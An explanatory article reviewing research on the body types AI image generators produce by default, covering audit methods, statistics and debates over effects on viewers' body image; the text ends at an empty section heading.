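# Default body types in AI image generators and the evidence on how they affect viewers

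## What is the concern, and what terms does it rest on?

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. If a user types only "a photo of a person", the prompt gives no age, sex, skin colour or body size, but a photograph of a person has to show all of them, so the model supplies them. A generator's default output is what it shows for a trait that the prompt leaves open. For body size, studies so far mostly find that the default is thin for women and lean, often muscular, for men. Some body-image researchers think that such pictures could make people unhappier with their own bodies.

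Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned pictures, mostly taken from the web. The trained model reflects which visual features tend to go with which words. To make a new picture, many generators start from random noise and adjust it in small steps until the result fits the prompt. The noise differs on every run, so the same prompt gives a different person each time, and a default is a tendency that shows only across many pictures. The default also depends on the model and the exact wording of the prompt. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran "a human being, photorealistic" 400 times through each of two commercial generators. Face-analysis software classed 99% of the people from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as men and 87% of those from Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image as women. When "someone" replaced "a human being", GPT Image produced mostly women.

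Early research on bias in AI image generators focused on gender and skin tone. The *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) groups earlier work under gender, skin tone and geo-cultural bias. A year later, *Decoding Fatphobia* (Warren, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) described body weight as a bias that nobody had yet studied in AI images.

### From a prompt to a viewer

The worry about viewers is a causal argument, and it needs four things to be true:

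1. Generators favour certain bodies when the prompt does not specify one.
2. The resulting pictures reach many people.
3. They change the mix of bodies that people see.
4. That change harms body image or eating.

In *How AI's distorted body ideals could contribute to body dysmorphia*, Thibodeau, Sabiston and Gollish (2026) report that their own study found skewed default body types in AI-generated images. They reason from this that people who repeatedly see such pictures will take on unrealistic standards, feel bad about themselves, and then diet, over-exercise or drop out of sport.

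Any of the four links can fail even if the others hold. A skewed default matters little to the public if few people publish default pictures, or if those who do publish write detailed prompts and discard most results. A million AI pictures of slim women don't change the mix of bodies people see if they replace a million stock photographs of equally slim models. That mix also includes the people they meet offline. Zoë Bisbing, a therapist whom Axios interviewed for *The body image battle is real in 2026* (2026), agrees that the thin ideal is getting thinner but points out that varied bodies are still easy to find on the street, at the beach and in social media feeds.

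The links could also reinforce one another. Katy Bruchmann, who runs a laboratory on social comparison at Santa Clara University, described to Axios a cycle that starts with very thin celebrities. Virtual influencers, computer-generated personas that post on social media as if they were people, imitate these celebrities, and as they multiply, they change the standard real people try to meet. In University Affairs' *AI bots push beauty stereotypes*, Thibodeau describes another cycle, in which AI images go online, later models are trained on them, and the range of bodies narrows again.

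The evidence covers the two ends of the chain much better than its middle. An audit, meaning a study that generates many images from fixed prompts and counts the traits of the people shown, tests only the first link. Most research on media effects tests the last link, using other kinds of image, such as magazine photographs, television and the Instagram posts of real people. Joining the two requires assuming that a generated picture affects a viewer much as a photograph does. Some studies now test that assumption directly, but a recent review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, calls the work on generative AI and eating disorders relatively small. In the University of Toronto's *U of T study asks AI to generate male and female body images*, the researchers also say that the effect of AI images on self-esteem, motivation and body image still needs research.

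### Body ideals, dissatisfaction and eating disorders

The thin ideal is the cultural standard that presents a very slender body as the desirable one, mainly for women. The fit ideal prizes low body fat and visible muscle. *Fit-Ideal Internalisation and Disordered Eating in Adolescent Girls* (Baceviciene, Balciuniene and Jankauskiene, 2026) describes its spread among women through "fitspiration" posts, which pair lean, muscular bodies with messages about diet and exercise. *The degree to which the cultural ideal is internalized predicts judgments* cites an interview study that broke the ideal for men down into overall muscularity, leanness, height, a V-shaped torso and a muscled abdomen.

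Most people know these standards but don't necessarily hold themselves to them. Internalisation means adopting a cultural ideal as one's own standard, and researchers measure it by asking how far people agree with a set of statements. One common scale for the thin ideal includes "Slender women are more attractive", which arguably measures a belief about other women more than a goal for oneself. The fit-ideal test that Baceviciene and her co-authors translated into Lithuanian is more personal, because its 20 items also cover whether a lean, toned body earns respect from others and how much time the respondent spends working towards one.

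Internalisation is central to the most common explanation of how pictures could affect people, the Tripartite Influence Model. *Images of bodies in mass and social media and body dissatisfaction* describes how, in this model, media, peers and parents each affect how people feel about their bodies, both directly and by leading them to internalise an ideal and compare themselves with others. When the other person seems better looking, psychologists call this upward appearance comparison. Media images are only one of the three influences in the model, so changing the images alone would leave much of the pressure in place.

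Most of these studies measure body dissatisfaction, meaning negative feelings about one's own body. It can be a passing state or a lasting trait, and the difference affects how much a laboratory result can show. The Body Image States Scale asks six questions about how a person feels "right now" about things such as their weight or attractiveness, each with nine possible answers. Mebarak Chams, Tinoco and colleagues (2019), in *The Spanish Body Image State Scale*, gave it to 1,137 young Colombians along with a questionnaire on lasting dissatisfaction. The two scores correlated at −0.58 (negative because higher scores on the state scale mean more satisfaction). People who generally dislike their bodies therefore tend to feel worse at a given moment, but there are plenty of exceptions. A drop in someone's state score after ten minutes of looking at models does not establish that their usual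 feelings have changed.

Eating disorders are distinct from body dissatisfaction. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), in *Eating Disorders* (2024), defines them as serious, biologically influenced illnesses with severe disturbances of eating behaviour. People with anorexia nervosa keep their weight dangerously low, and people with bulimia nervosa binge and then purge. Dissatisfaction is far more common than either illness. *Who Is the Fairest One of All?* (Ferguson, Winegard and Winegard, 2011) estimates that 40–50% of women in Western societies are dissatisfied with their bodies, while roughly 0.3% of young women have anorexia and 1% have bulimia. Estimates of dissatisfaction depend heavily on how a survey defines it, and *The Moderating Effect of Suggestibility* cites recent figures of only 14–22% for women. Even at these lower figures, and even if every woman with anorexia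 or bulimia disliked her body, about nine in ten dissatisfied women would have neither illness. Many researchers study dissatisfaction because they consider it a risk factor for eating disorders, but an experiment that makes viewers briefly less satisfied does not show that pictures cause illness.

Body mass index (BMI), the usual measure of body size in this literature, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A person who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 65 kg has a BMI of 65 / 1.70², or about 22.5. For adults, the standard categories are underweight (below 18.5), normal weight (18.5 to just under 25), overweight (25 to just under 30) and obese (30 and above). Children and teenagers have separate cut-offs by age and sex. Warren and colleagues cite figures showing that about 31% of US adults are overweight, 42% are obese and 1.6% are underweight. BMI does not distinguish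 fat from muscle, so a heavily muscled athlete can count as overweight. It also has political critics. Aisha Sobey, who studies technology and body size at the University of Cambridge, says in The Good Robot's *AI Needs Fat Liberation! with Aisha Sobey* (2025) that BMI was originally meant to describe populations, and that insurance companies popularised it to charge some customers more.

### How to read an effect size

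Studies of media effects usually compare two groups using an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. Dividing by it lets readers compare studies that used different questionnaires. A similar measure, *g*, includes a small correction for small samples. *The Unique Associations of Thin-Ideal Internalization and Internalized Weight Stigma* (Harris, Hahn and Forney, 2025) measured body dissatisfaction in American students on a scale where scores ran from 0 to 28, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. On that scale, *d* = 0.3 would be a gap of about two points.

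The same number, *d*, can also be converted into the chance that a random person from the higher-scoring group scores higher than a random person from the other group. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the difference between two such people's scores has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single score. The chance is then Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given value. At *d* = 0.3 this is Φ(0.21), or about 58%, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

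Some studies report a correlation, *r*, instead of *d*. With groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.3 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.15, and squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in scores associated with group membership, here around 2%. Because *d* is based on averages, it does not show how the change is distributed among viewers. A *d* of 0.3 could mean that every viewer became slightly less satisfied, or that one viewer in five dropped by one and a half standard deviations and the rest did not change, which would be a very different public health problem.

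### What each kind of study can show

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different pictures. For instance, Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assigned 137 Chinese women at random to one of four image conditions in *The impact of viewing thinness and fitness transformation images*. Random assignment tends to balance other differences between the groups, so a gap between them afterwards is evidence that the pictures caused it. The meaning of that gap depends on which images are compared. The experiments that Groesz, Levine and Murnen (2002) pooled in *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction* compared images of thin models with others, such as images of average-size or plus-size models, so a difference could come partly from the larger models making viewers feel better. Experiments are also short and mostly measure temporary states,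 such as how viewers feel about their bodies at that moment.

A cross-sectional survey measures everything once and looks for associations. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development*, a survey in Mexico, reports that children with more exposure to generative AI were less satisfied with their bodies. The exposure may have lowered their satisfaction, or children who already disliked how they looked may have been keener to try out improved versions of themselves. Something else, such as time spent online, may also have caused both.

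Longitudinal studies follow the same people over time. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Risk Factors and Prodromal Symptoms* tracked adolescent girls and young women for three years to see which earlier measurements predicted the onset of an eating disorder. Such studies establish the order of events, which a single survey cannot do, and they can detect lasting change and actual diagnoses. They do not rule out a hidden common cause of both media use and eating disorders, because researchers do not assign participants the media they see.

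### Where researchers disagree

Many body-image researchers see AI images as a known risk on a larger scale. They start from decades of research on magazines and television. Grabe, Ward and Hyde (2008) concluded in *The role of the media in body image concerns among women* that this research supports a link between thin-ideal images and body image concerns. The researchers worried about AI add that images of generated people cost little to produce and are hard to avoid. They also don't expect viewers to dismiss the images as fake. Brooke Bennett, who directs a body-image laboratory at Clemson University, suggested to Axios that a viewer may know an image is artificial but still think that other people don't know and will expect her to look like that.

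Ferguson and colleagues, who are sceptical of the older evidence, put the link between media exposure and dissatisfaction at *r* = 0.08 to 0.17. That range includes Grabe's estimate for the same outcome, so the disagreement is only partly about the size of the link. They also question whether such a small link deserves clinical concern, and how much of it would remain with better controls. They think psychologists should give peers more of the attention they now give the media. The subtitle of Ferguson's later review, *In the eye of the beholder* (2013), makes the narrower claim that thin-ideal media "affects some, but not most, viewers". If that is right, the average across all viewers is a poor guide, and it is more useful to ask which people are vulnerable.

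A third group of scholars objects to the defaults regardless of their effect on viewers. Sobey's *The thinness of GenAI* (2025) examined 649 images from nine free generators, none of which produced a fat person unless the prompt asked for one. (Writers in this field use "fat" as a neutral description.) Sobey objects that the models set a standard of what a person looks like and leave fat people out of it. This argument depends only on the first of the four links and the moral premise that such exclusion is wrong, so it would hold even if experiments found no effect on viewers. Warren and colleagues make a similar argument about erasure but add that missing fat bodies may increase stigma. That is a factual prediction about how viewers treat other people, which studies of how viewers feel about their own bodies do not test.

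Harm to viewers and unfair representation can also call for different remedies. A label that marks a picture as AI-generated is meant to protect the viewer and does nothing for the people the generator leaves out. Adding larger bodies does not necessarily represent those people fairly either. When Sobey asked for fat people, many of the results were cartoonish, sad-faced or anatomically wrong. She told The Good Robot that she was partly relieved not to see herself represented, since it might mean that the companies had not scraped pictures of people like her.

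## How can a generator's default body types be measured?

Most of the methods for auditing body size can come from earlier work on gender and skin tone. Of the 36 papers that the 2024 *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* reviewed, 32 dealt with gender and only six with culture. Researchers have since studied other traits. In 2025, the year of the audits by Warren and Sobey, Porikli and Porikli labelled people as underweight, average or overweight in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*. *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025) includes body type among the questions that an automated tool generated for checking pictures of people. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (2026) introduced a benchmark for disability stereotypes. Body size is still a side topic, though. When Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed how researchers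 evaluate generators in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, they named gender, race, age, disability and occupation but not body size.

Balestri's neutral-prompt audit is the best template, although it measured gender, race, age and skin tone but not body size. It ran four prompts 400 times each on each of two commercial models, producing 3,200 images. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic" to discourage drawings. Balestri recorded the date of the model versions (28 January 2026), kept the default settings except for a fixed image size, discarded no images, and published the images and code. An audit of body size would follow the same steps: choosing prompts, fixing the version and settings, generating many images, coding the bodies, checking that the coders agree, and comparing the result with a benchmark.

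### Choosing the prompt

The prompt "a person" leaves body size open, so it comes close to testing a generator's default. "An athlete" refers to a group whose bodies do differ from the average. "A beautiful woman" tests which bodies the model associates with beauty, and a model with a varied default could still produce thin bodies for it. "A virtuous person" tests whether the model associates a moral word with a certain body size.

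The audit by Warren and colleagues is of this last kind. It used 40 prompts of the form "photo of a person who is [characteristic]", covering 20 pairs of opposites such as lazy and diligent. The team took the terms from fat-studies scholarship on moral stereotypes about weight. This design works well for comparing good traits with bad ones, but the average over all 40 prompts is a poor estimate of a default because it depends on which words the team chose. "Gluttonous" alone accounts for about half of all the people the raters classed as obese.

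Different neutral wordings can also produce different results. In Balestri's audit, GPT Image produced 64% men for "a person" and 92% for "an individual", while Gemini produced between 87% and 99.5% women whatever the wording. Neutral prompts also don't necessarily give results midway between those of flattering and unflattering prompts. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) compared all three kinds and found that the images of women from neutral prompts had the lightest skin of any group. An audit of body size therefore needs to test several neutral wordings and report the results for each separately.

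Prompt words that describe the picture rather than the person can also affect the results. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, began their prompts with "a portrait of" for one model and "a photo of" for another, because those openings gave the clearest faces. Measuring body size requires a picture from head to foot, but asking for a "full-body photo" might steer the model towards fashion photography, and so towards thinner people. An auditor could check this by comparing body sizes from prompts with and without "full-body", using only the pictures that show enough of the body.

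### Rewritten prompts and changing versions

Many products have a language model add detail to a user's prompt before sending it to the image model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT did this for DALL·E 3, the generator that Warren's team audited. Early test images had shown mostly white, young, female people, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. Its internal checks on the rewriting covered gender and race. The card also warns that ChatGPT and the API (which lets programs call the model) had different safeguards and could give different results.

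Prompts sent through the API were rewritten too. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, quotes documentation saying that the API rewrote prompts automatically and that users could not turn this off. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same rule for DALL·E 3 on its own cloud service, and adds that the rewriting varies from run to run. The methods section of the Warren audit does not mention any of this. If the rewriter turned "a person who is charitable" into "a slender older woman serving soup", the thin body in the picture would come from the language model rather than the image model.

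The audit still applies to the product, because its users got rewritten prompts too, but the rewriting makes it harder to tell what caused the result. The API returned the rewritten text with each image, so an auditor could have saved it and counted the words about body size.

Current products differ in how much control they give over prompt rewriting. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* tool documentation, a chat model that calls the image tool automatically revises the prompt and returns the revised text. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains that developers can instead select an image model directly. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* says that rewriting is on by default for several versions of its Imagen generator but that users can turn it off. Google returns the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words, and a neutral prompt can easily be that short.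 Running the same prompt with the rewriter on and off would show how much of a default body type comes from the rewriter and how much from the image model.

Companies also retire model versions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3* page now lists the model as shut down and removed from the API, so nobody can repeat the Warren audit on it, though other researchers can still rescore the audit's published images. Cost also limits which versions researchers test. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used fast, cheap versions instead of better, more expensive ones from the same families, and its results may not hold for the expensive ones.

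### How many images are enough?

If an audit finds no fat people, how common could they still be? Let *p* be the true share of fat people that a given prompt and model would produce in the long run. The chance that *n* independent images contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

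If none of 100 images shows a fat person, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, according to what statisticians call the rule of three. If none of 2,000 does, the rate could be as high as about 0.15%. An auditor needs about 300 images without a fat person to rule out a rate above 1%.

The formula assumes that every image comes from the same prompt and model. Warren and colleagues found no fat person among 2,023 people from their 20 positive prompts, which had about 100 images each. The resulting upper limit of 0.15% applies only to the average rate across the 20 prompts. One prompt could have a true rate of 3% if the other 19 were at zero. Small counts above zero are also imprecise. For example, finding five fat people in 100 images is consistent with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

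Generating more images makes the estimate for one prompt more precise but doesn't show how much the result depends on the prompt's wording. With 400 images, the margin of error on a percentage is at most about five points, yet changing "a human being" to "someone" lowered GPT Image's share of men by 72 points. Generating 200 images for each of ten wordings will therefore usually reveal more about a model's defaults than generating 2,000 for one. The results apply only to the model tested, since defaults differ between models. GPT Image and Gemini, for example, have opposite gender defaults.

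The count also depends on which images are discarded or blocked. Porikli and Porikli excluded distorted and abstract images. DALL·E 3 blocked some of the requests from Warren's team that contained words such as "lazy" and "disgusting", so the team reran the script until each request went through. If the filters were more likely to block some kinds of picture than others, the remaining images are not a random sample.

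### Coding bodies by eye

Human coders usually use a figure rating scale, a row of bodies from very thin to very fat, and pick the figure closest to the person in the picture. Warren and colleagues used ten figures and matched them to the BMI categories: 1–2 for underweight, 3–5 for normal weight, 6–7 for overweight and 8–10 for obese. Four members of their research group independently scored all the images, and the four scores were averaged.

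Averaging the raters' scores produces some values that fall between categories, and the way these were classified makes the images look thinner than ordinary rounding would. For "lazy", the lowest average was 2.75, yet 5% of the people counted as underweight, so a person with three scores of 3 and one of 2 was classed as underweight. For "good", the highest average was 5.75 and nobody counted as overweight, so a person with three 6s and one 5 was classed as normal weight. These rules probably inflate the underweight share more than they lower the overweight share, since only two of the 20 positive prompts produced anyone with an average above 5.

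Porikli and Porikli used three labels, underweight, average and overweight, and admit that assigning them is subjective. "Average" is especially ambiguous because the median American adult is overweight, according to the US data that Warren's team cites. A coder who thinks of typical Americans could therefore label the same body differently from one who thinks of BMI charts. A row of body figures gives both coders the same reference points, but it runs only from thin to fat, so an audit of the fit ideal also needs a scale for muscle.

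Coders can also agree by luck, especially when nearly all the bodies are alike. Suppose two coders each label 95% of people "not fat" and 5% "fat" completely at random. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the pictures. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders actually agreed on 95% of the pictures, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47, which is much weaker agreement than 95% suggests. For a ten-point scale, researchers would use a version of kappa that treats a one-point disagreement as smaller than a five-point one. The main results of the Warren audit include average scores but no measure of agreement. Hiding the prompts from the coders would also help, since a coder who knows that a picture came from a prompt containing "lazy" may see a heavier body.

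Coders can't always judge body size from a picture, because a winter coat hides the waist and a portrait may show only the face and shoulders. Naik and Nushi asked three annotators about the gender, race and age of the person in each picture, accepted the majority answer, and dropped the picture if all three disagreed. Researchers auditing body size could do the same, but they would have to report how many pictures they dropped and from which prompts. If a generator tends to put larger people in loose clothes, discarding unclear pictures would lead the researchers to undercount those people.

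### Estimating body size with software

Software can score thousands of pictures by the same rule. One approach predicts BMI directly from a photograph. The model in *Digital Scale* (2025) was off by 7.9% on average for full-body photographs of real people, and by about 13% on a collection outside its training data. For a person with a BMI of 25, those errors are about 2 and 3.3 points, while the normal-weight category is 6.5 points wide. Such a tool could estimate the average of many pictures if its errors cancelled out, but it would often put individuals in the wrong category. The model did worse still with pictures of only a torso or face.

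Another approach fits a three-dimensional body model to the picture and measures the model. Ruiz, Bellver and colleagues (2022), in *Human Body Measurement Estimation with Adversarial Augmentation*, trained a system on silhouettes of real people, only about 12% of whom had a BMI of 30 or more. They then used a second program to search for simulated bodies that the system measured badly. The search mostly found heavy bodies, with an average BMI of 35.8. The mean error on these was 92.2 mm, compared with 34.8 mm on randomly simulated bodies. Because the search selected for large errors, 92.2 mm overstates the error for a typical heavy person, but the results do show that the system is weakest on heavy bodies.

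In the same study, the average error for the waist was about 15 mm with front and side silhouettes plus the person's height and weight, and about 32 mm with a single front view and neither number. The second case is closer to that of a generated person, who has no height or weight to enter and usually appears in only one picture. If the picture shows only part of the body, it is also harder to tell a small person near the camera from a large one further away. *A Simple Strategy for Body Estimation from Partial-View Images* (2024) tries to reduce this difficulty.

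Errors on unusual bodies may also lean in one direction. Aiersilan, Cheng and Hahn (2026), in *Investigating Anthropometric Fidelity in SAM 3D Body*, tested a recent system on people with features such as pregnancy, scoliosis or muscle loss in old age, and found that it pulled their shapes towards the average. A tool with this fault would miss some very thin and very fat people, making a generator's output look more uniform than it is. *ShapeBoost* (2024), a method designed to cope with clothing, is inaccurate for muscular bodies.

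Developers are trying to fix the training data. *Controlling Human Shape and Pose in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that only about 4% of the samples in one standard dataset had overweight or obese shapes, and adds more of them for its own tests. *BEDLAM2.0* (2025), a collection of simulated people, was built to include more bodies with a high BMI. For now, the safest design is probably to have people score a random sample from every prompt and to check the software against their scores separately for thin, average, fat and muscular bodies.

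### Choosing a benchmark

A count of generated body types can show a skew only when compared with a benchmark. Smith and colleagues describe two common targets: equal shares for every group, and shares that match real-world statistics. In a study of occupations, Naik and Nushi compared generated images with labour statistics and image search results. For body size, the corresponding benchmarks are equal shares of each weight category, national weight statistics, and the photographs people already see.

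The choice of benchmark can change whether a generator appears biased. Across all its prompts, the Warren audit classed 24% of people as underweight and about 3% as overweight or obese. The underweight share is 15 times the 1.6% among US adults, but it is almost exactly right if the target is an equal 25% for each of the four BMI categories. The shortfall of overweight and obese people is about 70 percentage points against US adults and 47 against equal shares, and it could be close to zero against fashion photographs. Porikli and Porikli collected 8,000 pictures from Google Image Search, using the same prompts as for their generators, to compare generated images with existing ones.

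Comparing a generator's images with national statistics for adults of all ages can also make a skew in age look like a skew in weight. OpenAI found that DALL·E 3 tended to show young people, and adults usually gain weight as they approach middle age. Matching the benchmark to the apparent age and sex of the people in the images would separate the two skews. The choice of country matters too, because the same images would look less skewed when compared with a population that has fewer overweight people.

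None of these benchmarks is fair by definition. Naik and Nushi point out that a generator could match the labour market perfectly and still reproduce its biases. Giving each weight category an equal share would make one person in four underweight, which few critics of thin defaults would want. Smith and colleagues note that many audits measure the distance to a target but have no threshold for what counts as close enough.

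The right comparison depends on the concern. Comparing generated images with the population can show whether generators leave fat people out, but the photographs those images would replace or appear alongside are a more relevant comparison for concerns about the effect on viewers.

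## Which body types do image generators produce?

When OpenAI released DALL·E 3 in October 2023, it acknowledged in the system card that the people the model generated by default matched "stereotypical and conventional ideals of beauty", and warned that such models may reduce the representation of diverse body types. The card includes sample pictures but no counts. Researchers have since counted body types in at least six audits, mostly of generators released between 2022 and 2024. In most of these audits, fat people are rare or absent unless the prompt asks for them or mentions something like overeating. The findings vary more on how thin the other people are.

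### Forty character words and DALL·E 3

Warren and colleagues carried out the largest audit devoted to weight. They prompted DALL·E 3 with their 40 character words, and the 4,028 people it generated averaged 3.53 on the ten-figure scale, which is slim but within the normal range. Of these people, 24.4% counted as underweight, compared with 1.6% of US adults, and 3.4% counted as overweight or obese, compared with 73% of US adults.

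None of the 20 positive prompts produced a fat person. People from the 20 negative prompts scored higher on average (3.80 against 3.26), and the negative word produced heavier people in 15 of the 20 pairs. Fat "lazy" people were typically shown on couches and overeating, while "diligent" people were shown working or exercising. Warren and colleagues conclude that DALL·E 3 links thinness with good character and fatness with bad character.

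The link between fatness and bad character comes mostly from five words, all connected with appetite, effort or health. "Gluttonous" produced 52 of the 138 fat people (38%), and "immoderate", "lazy", "unhealthy" and "greedy" produced another 67, bringing the total to 86%. (The published table lists only 1% of the "gluttonous" people as overweight, but that row adds up to 91%, and the overall totals fit 10%.)

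"Sinful", "immoral", "ungodly" and "bad" are more purely moral words, and none of them produced a fat person. People generated from "sinful", "immoral" and "bad" scored about 0.3 higher than people generated from the opposite words, which is about a third of the distance between two neighbouring figures on the scale. Leaving out the four pairs with the largest differences (those with "gluttonous", "immoderate", "greedy" and "lazy") shrinks the average gap from 0.54 to just under 0.2. DALL·E 3 seems to have associated fatness with overindulgence and idleness more than with immorality in general.

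Thinness did not always go with virtue either. The word "poor" produced the thinnest people, with an average score of 2.47 and 87% of them underweight, whereas 80% of "wealthy" people had a normal weight. Warren and colleagues explain this by the historical association of poverty with hunger, but note that in the modern United States poverty often goes with fatness. For "unhealthy", 54% of the people were underweight and 14% were fat. "Healthy" produced no fat people, but 46% were underweight, including a woman with clearly visible ribs. The average scores for these two words differ by only about 0.15, even though the two sets of pictures are quite different.

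None of the audit's 40 prompts was neutral, but the results give a strong hint about the default. The average body-size score was between 3.1 and 3.9 for 33 of the 40 words, including "irrational", "refined", "sloppy" and "competent". Since words with such different meanings barely changed the average, a prompt with no adjective would probably have given a similar result.

Another problem with the comparison to US adults is that the raters matched pictures to drawn figures, while the national statistics use BMI. A clothed person with a BMI of 26 counts as overweight but may not look it, so the raters would probably have classed some overweight Americans as normal. This can't explain the shortage of obese people, who make up 42% of US adults and 2.1% of the generated people. The excess of underweight people is less certain, because the audit's category rules probably inflated it and it is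 hard to tell a BMI of 18 from a BMI of 19 by eye.

### Prompts without character words

Sobey's *The thinness of GenAI* comes closer to testing a neutral prompt. It found no fat people unless the prompt asked for a larger body, and no visibly disabled people by default in any of the nine free generators. Sobey's talk *How Body Standards are Embedded in Generative AI Image Models*, which draws on the same research, says that generators asked for a person tend to show someone thin, able-bodied and beautiful.

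This result is based on fewer than 649 images, because some prompts asked for larger bodies. If half the images came from prompts that left size open, each generator contributed about 36 of them, and finding no fat person among 36 is compatible with a true rate of up to 8%. The same result across all nine generators is stronger evidence than the result for any one of them. Sobey also interpreted the images qualitatively, which is a good way to notice how people are portrayed but doesn't show where the bodies fall between very thin and average.

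For *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) generated 9,060 images with Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney in February and October 2024. They used the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with [disease]" for 29 conditions. Two raters independently judged each person's weight, and a third helped settle disagreements. Depending on the generator, 3% to 5% of the patients looked overweight, compared with 32% of the general population in World Health Organization figures.

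The 3–5% figure may understate the shortage of overweight people, because one of the 29 conditions was obesity. If most of the pictures of patients with obesity showed overweight people, those pictures would account for nearly all of the 3–5%. Pictures for the other 28 conditions would then show almost no overweight people, even though those conditions included type 2 diabetes and heart attacks, which are more common among heavier people.

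However, the images showed only faces, and Wiegand and colleagues warn that a face is a poor guide to BMI. Their raters agreed well (κ = 0.84), but they could all have missed the same overweight people. The raters judged 88–96% of the patients to be normal weight and only 1–7% underweight, so the four generators produced few very thin faces as well as few fat ones.

### Men, athletes and muscle

The scale that Warren's team used can't distinguish a slim man from a lean, muscular one. Researchers at the University of Toronto scored body fat and muscularity separately, first in a small study, *The ‘Ideal’ Body According to AI*. It covered 48 images from Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. Half of the images showed athletes, and half showed women.

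All of the athletes in the images had low or very low body fat, as did 95.6% of the non-athletes (consistent with 22 of 23 images). The groups differed more in muscularity, with 91.7% of the athletes highly muscular compared with 37.5% of the non-athletes. The non-athlete figure represents only nine of 24 images, so the true rate could be between about 21% and 57%. Men were significantly more muscular than women.

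The team then analysed 300 images from the same three platforms. According to the University of Toronto's *New KPE study investigates the ideal body, according to AI* (2025), the prompts asked for female and male bodies, female and male athletes' bodies, and athletes' bodies with no sex given. When the prompt did not give the athlete's sex, 90% of the images showed a man. Thibodeau and colleagues classed 87.5% of the women as thin, 68.4% of the men as lean and 54.2% of the men as muscular. Of the athletes, 98.4% were lean and 93.4% muscular. Non-athletes varied more in size, but none of the 300 images showed a larger body, so their sizes must have ranged from thin to roughly average.

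These results support the idea that generators show women according to the thin ideal and men according to the fit ideal. The University of Toronto describes the men as more often shirtless and "hyper-muscular". But the wording of the prompts may have contributed, because "a male body" emphasizes the body more than "a man" does, and web pictures with such captions may come disproportionately from fitness and modelling. Of the images of women, 87.5% showed revealing clothing, which would be unusual for photographs of women in general.

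The published percentages also don't separate ordinary men from male athletes. If the 54.2% includes athletes, nearly all of whom were muscular, the share of ordinary men who were muscular was lower, perhaps much lower. Either way, a sizeable minority of the generated men were not muscular, so muscularity in men looks like a weaker default than thinness in women.

Neither Toronto study compares these shares with the muscularity of real people, and muscle has no standard statistic comparable to BMI for weight. For athletes, a high share of lean bodies is partly accurate, since most sports reward low body fat. The bias is in how uniform the bodies are, because a generator that never shows large bodies leaves out athletes such as shot-putters, rugby props and heavyweight weightlifters.

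### Generators that did produce larger bodies

Porikli and Porikli tested two models that anyone can download, Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and Flux-1 (2024), on 160 topics, such as jobs, emotions and political views. Both models produced plenty of people whom the coders labelled overweight, which fits less well with the idea that generators avoid fat people. The table gives the percentages for some of the prompt groups.

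| Prompts | Stable Diffusion 1.5: underweight / average / overweight | Flux-1: underweight / average / overweight |
|---|---|---|
| Positive attributes | 1 / 92 / 7 | 20 / 66 / 14 |
| Negative attributes | 12 / 59 / 29 | 40 / 28 / 32 |
| Positive actions | 0 / 99 / 1 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Negative actions | 0 / 78 / 22 | 0 / 80 / 20 |
| Positive emotions | 0 / 74 / 26 | no figures |
| Negative emotions | 5 / 69 / 26 | no figures |
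| Democrat | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 60 / 40 |
| Republican | 0 / 74 / 26 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Communist | 0 / 50 / 50 | 0 / 10 / 90 |

In both models, prompts with negative attributes and actions produced more overweight people than prompts with positive ones, as in DALL·E 3. Like DALL·E 3, Flux-1 also produced both extremes for negative attributes, with 40% of people underweight and 32% overweight. The negative attributes included "poor", so hunger may again explain some of the thin bodies. The share of overweight people was 26% for both positive and negative emotions.

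Some prompts favoured a body type more directly. The positive attributes included "attractive" and "fit", and requests for a fit person predictably produce few fat people. The political results may come from small samples. Flux-1's body-type percentages for political prompts are all multiples of ten, which suggests that the coders labelled only 10 or 20 images per prompt.

This audit may have found so many more overweight people for several reasons. It used different models and subjects, and a prompt about fighting or communism produces different kinds of pictures than a prompt for a refined person. The coding was also looser. Porikli and Porikli had no reference figures and reported no measure of agreement, so they may have counted slimmer bodies as overweight than Warren's team did. They may also have counted many slim people as "average", which would explain why Stable Diffusion 1.5 appears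 to have produced almost nobody underweight.

Image generators sometimes show fat people even when the prompt doesn't ask for them, depending on the model and the subject. But for most of the prompt groups in the table, the overweight share is well below the 73% among US adults. Porikli and Porikli compared the generated images with their Google Image Search pictures on race, gender and place, but not on body type. A comparison of body type would have helped show whether the people in generated images are thinner than those in pictures people already find online.

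### How body size varies with sex, race and age

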